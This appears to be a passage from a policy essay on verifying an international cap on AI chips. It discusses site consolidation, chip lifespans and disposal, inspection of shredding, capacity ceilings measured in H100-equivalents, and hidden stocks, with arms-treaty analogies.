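The two-year timetable conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives governments 120 days to collect everything above 16 H100e. Two years is more believable, and the longer timetable would also secure most of the chips early, because large data centres hold most of them.

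Consolidation would leave inspectors fewer sites to visit. If every site had at least 10,000 H100e, a stock of 20 million could occupy at most 2,000 sites. At an average of 40,000 per site, it would occupy 500 sites, fewer than the Soviet Union declared under the CFE Treaty. Parties would also have to gather their chips into fewer places on request, and inspectors might have to be able to reach each site from an international airport within, for example, 12 hours.

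Requiring chips to be kept only at declared sites would also help enforce a cap. A cluster found anywhere else would be a violation in itself, and inspectors could prove it without knowing the national total, just as arms-treaty inspectors could with an unlisted missile.

The exemption for small clusters makes sense for a ban on large training runs, but under a cap it could leave many chips uncounted. If 10,000 laboratories and companies each kept 15 H100e, a country could legally have 150,000 H100e outside the count. The parties could handle this as New START handled bombers, by agreeing on a fixed number to count in place of the real one. For example, the treaty might subtract 150,000 H100e from each country's ceiling, regardless of how many its small owners actually had.

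### What consolidation would cost

The draft requires approval from the agreement's technical body and 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within one country. At the 2025 rate of sales, chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s would be in the notice period at any time. Sellers could give notice before a chip was finished, so these chips wouldn't have to sit idle. The wait would be a bigger problem for a company that needed a replacement quickly or wanted to sell surplus chips before the price fell.

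The draft would normally allow chip sales between member countries and block sales to anyone else. A chipmaker could therefore lose its customers in every country that stayed out. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason for countries to join. It could also encourage non-member countries to build their own chip industries, although the draft would deny them the manufacturing equipment too.

Small owners would face a different problem, because three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit. A university department with 24 H100s would have to send them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy such chips or subsidise the electricity at the new site. In the United States, the government might have to use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensating the owners.

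The most intrusive provisions are the continuous checks on what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these could expose sensitive information, and they would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at military and intelligence sites. They also concede that other members might consider this unfair. A cap would avoid much of this dispute because it needs no such checks.

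One objection is that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing and monitors chip owners. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That answer will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. Governments that wanted a cap only to preserve a balance between them would need better safeguards against abuse.

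Another objection is that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, so tracking down the existing stock isn't worth the effort. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is convincing if a few hundred chips could train a forbidden model, but less so for a cap between rivals, since 500,000 missing H100e would be 5% of a cap of 10 million but only 1% of a cap of 50 million.

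The hardest problem is a government that undermines its own round-up of chips. National police and regulators would do most of the searching, and each side would suspect the other of not looking very hard. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to deal with this. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

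A treaty with a significant quantity of 100,000 H100e could use a milder version. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100e, such as the university with 24 H100s, would report their chips but keep them on their own premises. Only larger clusters would have to be at monitored sites. A government would need more than 100 clusters below that limit to hide 100,000 H100e, and staff at any of them might reveal it.

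## Short service lives, replacement and disposal

The United States deployed its first Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and still relies on them, with newer fuel and guidance. Most of the silos it declared when New START began were still in its declarations at the end. Few AI chips will stay with one owner that long, which affects two of the ten counting conventions. The first, counting every chip until its owner eliminates it, would require inspectors to witness the destruction of millions of chips a year, which looks feasible. The second, a fixed ceiling on the number of chips, works badly because normal replacement could triple a country's computing capacity in five years. Short service lives also help less with hidden chips than one might hope. Old chips become unimportant as computing capacity grows, and a cap would stop most of that growth.

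### How long a chip lasts

A chip can break, become unprofitable to run, or reach the end of the period over which its owner writes off its cost. Most published lifespans refer to only one of these.

The best-known evidence on breakage comes from 2024, when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B language model on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI cites 268 GPU-related failures in the same run, equivalent to an annual failure rate of 11% per GPU. An article on SpaceDaily gives Meta's annual rate as 9%, presumably based on fewer kinds of fault. Both figures overstate permanent losses, because a GPU that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart or repair.

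Epoch AI cites a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The study found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. But survival curves for the same machine, cited in Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, show that more than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. At six years, survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the GPU's position. Either most of the failures weren't fatal, or they were concentrated in the hotter parts of the machine.

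Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as a compromise between the Titan and Llama figures. This implies that 9% of chips fail within three years, half within five, and 98% within eight. Some chips seem to last longer. Goedecke notes that Google claims to run eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies would like investors to think that chips last, but making up such facts would be risky.

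The accounting dispute is over how many years companies should depreciate AI chips. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is realistic for AI chips. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports Burry's estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

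Mihir Kshirsagar makes a similar argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. The price of renting an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour at its peak to about $2.10 in December 2025. Where electricity is scarce, an owner can earn more by using an old chip's power to run a new one. Goedecke doesn't dispute that chips may have a short economic life, but he doubts the common claim that they physically last "three years at most". He traces it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect, and the quote probably came from a paid interview.

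Chips also stop being used for the most demanding work before they break. Epoch AI looked at how long developers kept using each chip design to train models that were among the ten largest at the time. For the five recent designs no longer used this way, the median time from release to last such use was 3.9 years.

A counting rule should follow a chip's physical life, because an unprofitable chip can still help train a forbidden model. Accounting life is irrelevant to the rule. Economic life affects when owners want to sell, but a cap would change that timing. Companies replace working H100s because they can buy something better, but a country at its ceiling would have more reason to keep them.

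### Eleven thousand removals a day

If 20 million chips last five years on average and the size of the stock stays constant, owners remove

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{5} = 4{,}000{,}000$$

chips a year, or about 11,000 a day. With a three-year life it would be 18,000 a day, and with a nine-year life 6,000. New START's entire combined allowance of 1,600 launchers and bombers would be gone before the end of the first afternoon.

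Actual removals are lower for now because most chips are new. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 900,000 chips for 2022 and roughly 7.7 million for the first nine months of 2025. If chips last five years, about 2,400 a day will reach the end of their lives in 2027, and about 28,000 a day in the first nine months of 2030. A treaty that began in 2027 would therefore have a few years to build up its disposal system.

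The stock is young because it has grown so fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in 8-bit computing capacity between mid-2025 and mid-2026 at 2.6 times. About 62% of the capacity in the middle of 2026 was therefore less than a year old, since

$$1 - \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 0.62$$

At Epoch AI's earlier growth figure of 3.3 times a year, the share would be 70%. Even an honest baseline declaration would soon be out of date.

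A binding cap would slow the rate at which a baseline declaration goes out of date. If a country could buy new chips only as it removed old ones, and replaced a fifth of its stock each year, 80% of the chips in the declaration would still be there after a year. The declaration would go out of date fastest if the parties signed while they were far below their ceilings.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals because growth makes them a small correction. Removals would matter more under a cap, where each one would let a country at its ceiling buy more chips. An owner who reported shredding 100,000 H100s but kept them could then buy 40,000 B200s. The country would be 100,000 H100e over the limit, but its records would appear correct.

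### Retired chips that still work

A chip that one company retires may be in use at another a week later. Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Titan to make way for its successor, Summit, although Titan could have kept running, according to Goedecke. Summit's 27,000 GPUs then ran from 2018 to 2024. The chips in a large computer often leave service together, so inspectors could plan one visit to cover tens of thousands of them.

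New START's rule for launchers would suit retired chips well. An empty silo counted toward the total until its owner converted or eliminated it. Likewise, a chip in storage, even a broken one, should count until someone destroys it. Owners at the ceiling would then have a good reason to hand in broken chips quickly, whereas they might otherwise keep them for years.

Spares should also count, because if the treaty exempted them, a country could install them all at once. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from an American research computer to estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. For a stock of 20 million chips, that is 1 to 4 million spares.

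Old chips are worth enough to tempt owners to sell them instead of destroying them. Epoch AI assumes that prices fall by 30% a year, so an H100 that cost $25,000 to $30,000 would sell for $4,200 to $5,000 after five years. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, expects chips to lose 85% to 90% of their value in three or four years. Even at his prices, 100,000 used H100s would be worth at least $250 million. Owners would also find buyers. An investment research firm quoted by Ma describes Chinese demand for AI chips as "insatiable" and expects the black market to keep supplying it. The price estimates above come from a market where supply is growing fast. Under a cap, old chips would probably be scarcer and more valuable.

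When a chip is exported, it has to move from the seller's national total to the buyer's. The treaty could let the exporting country subtract the chip only after the buyer's country has recorded the same serial number. Ordinary trade statistics aren't reliable enough to confirm these transfers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Without matching entries, Malaysia would still count chips that had already left, or a seller could report an export that never arrived.

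### From cutting up bombers to shredding chips

START I's elimination procedures relied on satellites. To eliminate a missile silo, its owner had to blow it up to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to at least eight, then leave the hole open for 90 days. The United States cut the wings and tails off its surplus B-52s at an air base in Arizona and left the pieces in the desert for 90 days. The cuts had to be in places where nobody could simply bolt the aircraft back together. Inspectors watched the destruction of mobile missiles, which satellites could more easily lose track of.

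Satellite images of shredded chips would not reveal what had been destroyed, so inspectors must be present when the chips go into the shredder. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors likewise observed destruction at the furnace. Checking chips at disposal is much easier than checking them in a data centre, because the owner has already removed them from the servers and inspection no longer interrupts their use. At ten seconds to read each serial number, 11,000 chips take about 30 hours, or a day's work for four inspectors. Even with several disposal plants in different countries, a few dozen people could do this for the whole world.

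Inspectors also need to know that the object being shredded is the chip on the list. A violator could put an H100's number on a cheap or broken part, have that destroyed, and keep the real H100. Inspectors could test a random sample by giving each chip a calculation that only a working H100 could finish in time.

If 1,000 chips in a batch of 10,000 were fake, testing 22 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 100 were fake, the chance would be about 20%. But to keep 10,000 chips this way, a violator would have to submit 100 such batches, and would almost certainly fail a test long before the last one. Testing 22 chips from each batch would require about 8,800 tests a year for 4 million chips, or nine inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks each. This is a small number of tests compared with the samples needed to check chips in use.

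Broken chips are the test's main weakness, because a real H100 that no longer starts fails just as a fake would. Inspectors could X-ray dead chips or open some to look at the silicon. They could also compare the share of dead chips with the owner's repair records. If a company had reported few faults and then handed in 40% of its chips dead, inspectors should look more closely. The treaty would probably have to let inspectors refuse credit for any chip they couldn't identify. An honest owner would lose very little under this rule if it had few such chips.

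A holding period would give inspectors time to select and test chips before destruction, but START I's 90 days would be too long. At 11,000 removals a day, about a million chips would be waiting at any time, most of them still working, and a government could take them back. A one-week wait would reduce this to 77,000. That is still a lot if the significant quantity is 10,000 H100e, so the chips should be kept in a sealed store with cameras and continue to count until they have been shredded. The owner could also cut through a connector or circuit board on arrival to make each chip harder to reuse, but inspectors would then have to test the chip before the cut.

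The disposal procedure must destroy both the processor and its memory, which somebody might otherwise reuse. Owners who paid tens of thousands of dollars per chip may object to shredding chips that still work. They could sell them to a country with room under its ceiling, but that wouldn't reduce the number of chips in the world.

### A ceiling that drifts upward

Suppose a treaty caps a country at one million chips, all of them the best available when it begins. Each year the country replaces a fifth of them with the latest model, which is $g$ times as fast as the previous year's. After five years it has replaced every chip, and its total capacity has grown by a factor of

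$$\frac{g + g^2 + g^3 + g^4 + g^5}{5}$$

*The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) collects three estimates of $g$. Epoch AI's long-run estimate for peak 16-bit performance is 1.36. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) studied the chips in leading AI supercomputers, for which Heffernan gives about 1.6. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, which is growth by a factor of 1.62 a year.

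| Yearly improvement per chip | Capacity after 5 years | Capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 2.8 times | 13 times |
| 1.6 | 5.1 times | 53 times |
| 1.62 | 5.4 times | 60 times |

The country never owns more than one million chips. New START lasted 15 years, so the ten-year column isn't an extreme case. A real stock would include some older chips at the start, and replacing them would add more capacity than the table shows.

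Chips also don't improve evenly from year to year. In Epoch AI's sales table, the average chip sold in the third quarter of 2024 had a capacity of about 0.60 H100e. A year later the average was about 1.44, or 2.4 times as high, mostly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips had arrived. One new generation isn't enough to extrapolate from, but if a treaty were signed just before a new generation arrived, its ceiling could be outdated before the first annual inspection.

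Limiting capacity in H100e instead of the number of chips would solve this. A country at its ceiling would have to destroy about 2.5 H100s to install a B200. Over five years of replacement, the number of chips allowed under a cap of one million H100e would fall from one million to about 440,000 if chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, or 300,000 if they improve by a factor of 1.6. Inspectors would have fewer chips to count, but each missing chip would represent more capacity.

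Even a ceiling in H100e would not hold some kinds of work constant as chips are replaced, because it has to use a fixed conversion formula. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article about Epoch AI's research, reports that by Epoch AI's model, one Nvidia GB300 chip can run eight times as many AI agents as an H200. In H100e it counts for only about 2.5 times as much. A country that replaced a million H200s with 400,000 GB300s would therefore stay at the same ceiling but could run more than three times as many agents. The model may exaggerate the gain, since the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed in a test with one AI system. Moving next from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should bring a much smaller increase, of about 2.2 times per chip.

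Better software can also increase a country's computing power without changing the hardware it declares, and a hardware limit can't prevent this. According to the research firm that Ma quotes, software improvements can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally.

### Battleships and replacement ages

The closest precedent for a capacity ceiling with steady replacement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. It measured every ship by its "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea but without fuel, so that the parties could count ships of different sizes toward one total. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

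The treaty also controlled how fast the navies could modernise. With some exceptions, they agreed not to start any new battleships for ten years. After that, a country could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old, and it had to scrap the old one by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target. If a ship sank by accident, the country could replace it at once. The treaty restricted refits too, because a navy could otherwise have rebuilt an old ship into a much better one.

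Tonnage was an imperfect measure of fighting power, just as H100e is of computing power. A battleship of the late 1930s was faster and better protected than one of the same weight from 1915. But under the 20-year rule, navies could replace only about a twentieth of their ships each year, so a fleet's fighting power per ton changed slowly. A fifth of a chip stock may be replaced every year, and chips improve much faster than battleships did.

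A high minimum age for replacement wouldn't work for chips, because most of them would break first. Suppose a treaty limited the number of chips and allowed owners to replace them only after ten years. If a tenth of the stock turned over each year, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 3 in the first five years, compared with 2.8 to 5.1 if a fifth turned over. But by Epoch AI's estimate of chip lifetimes, nearly every chip would fail before it reached ten years. Owners would rely on the exception for accidents, and some would break chips deliberately to use it.

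The parties could require an owner to replace a failed chip with one of no greater capacity, but that would amount to a capacity ceiling. Even under a ceiling, a minimum replacement age of perhaps three years could slow the drift in what each H100e can do, though it would cost owners money. Goedecke mentions a claim that Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the electricity, so a company that had to keep its A100s would use two and a half times as much power for the same work. Governments short of electricity would probably prefer to accept some drift and revise the conversion formula every few years.

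The 1922 treaty also set no limit on the number of cruisers, which fell below its definition of a battleship, so the navies competed in those instead. An H100e ceiling might similarly lead companies to use chips it didn't count, such as the graphics processors in gaming computers. Ma describes networks that combine unused chips in homes, offices and cryptocurrency-mining servers. These networks can be slower than a single data centre, but inspectors would have even less chance of counting their chips.

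### Waiting for hidden chips to become obsolete

Fast growth shrinks the share of computing power held in chips that a baseline declaration missed, but it does not remove those chips. Nvidia's A100 generation supplied 87% of the company's installed computing power at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later, according to Epoch AI. The generation's total capacity rose by about a tenth in that time, but the capacity of newer chips grew much more. A hidden stock of A100s would have lost about three-quarters of its share over the same period, even if every chip had remained in the stock.

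If world capacity grows 3.3 times a year, a hidden stock's share of it falls to $1/3.3^3$, or about 3% of its initial value, after three years. With the more recent growth of 2.6 times a year, it falls to about 6%. At that slower rate, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would fall from 0.5% of a world total of 20 million to about 0.03% of the total after three years.

But a cap is meant to stop this kind of growth. The effect on a hidden stock's size relative to declared capacity depends on which limit the parties choose:

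| Declared capacity | Hidden stock's relative size after 3 years |
|---|---|
| Grows 3.3 times a year | 3% of its initial value |
| Grows 2.6 times a year | 6% |
| Limited by number of chips | 49% to 65% |
| Limited in H100e | 100% |

The third row uses the same replacement rate as before, with yearly improvements of 1.6 and 1.36 times. None of the figures allow for chips that break. A treaty that keeps its ceiling from drifting therefore keeps hidden chips important. The parties could raise the ceiling on purpose, but that would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent large training runs.

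Breakage would shrink a hidden stock of chips somewhat. Under Epoch AI's assumed lifetimes, 91% of a stock of new chips would still work after three years. About 72% would still work if chips failed at the rate of GPU faults in the Llama run, counting every fault as fatal. A secret data centre might lose working chips faster than an ordinary one because its owner can't send faulty chips back to the manufacturer. However, the owner can take parts from dead servers and could have hidden some spares at the start.

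Better training methods could more than make up for these losses. If the operations needed for a given ability halve every year, 10,000 hidden H100e could do after three years what 80,000 could do at the start. If 28% of the chips had broken by then, the rest could still do what about 57,000 could do at the start. The hidden chips would have become more dangerous in absolute terms, even if everyone else used the same methods and had far more computing power.

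The violator might not get the full benefit of new methods, because some depend on features of newer chips, such as fast 4-bit arithmetic, and restrictions on research could keep others secret. The frontier lifespan of 3.9 years is a poor guide to how long a chip would stay useful to the violator, because it measures when companies stopped using a chip to compete for the largest models. A government training a model of a fixed, known level of danger would not need to compete.

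Hidden chips will eventually break, whereas a hidden missile could remain a threat for decades if maintained. Epoch AI estimates that 98% of the chips would break within eight years, but judging by Google's old TPUs, inspectors should allow at least ten. They could then stop searching for the original hidden stock, provided that factory monitors had kept new chips from being added to it.
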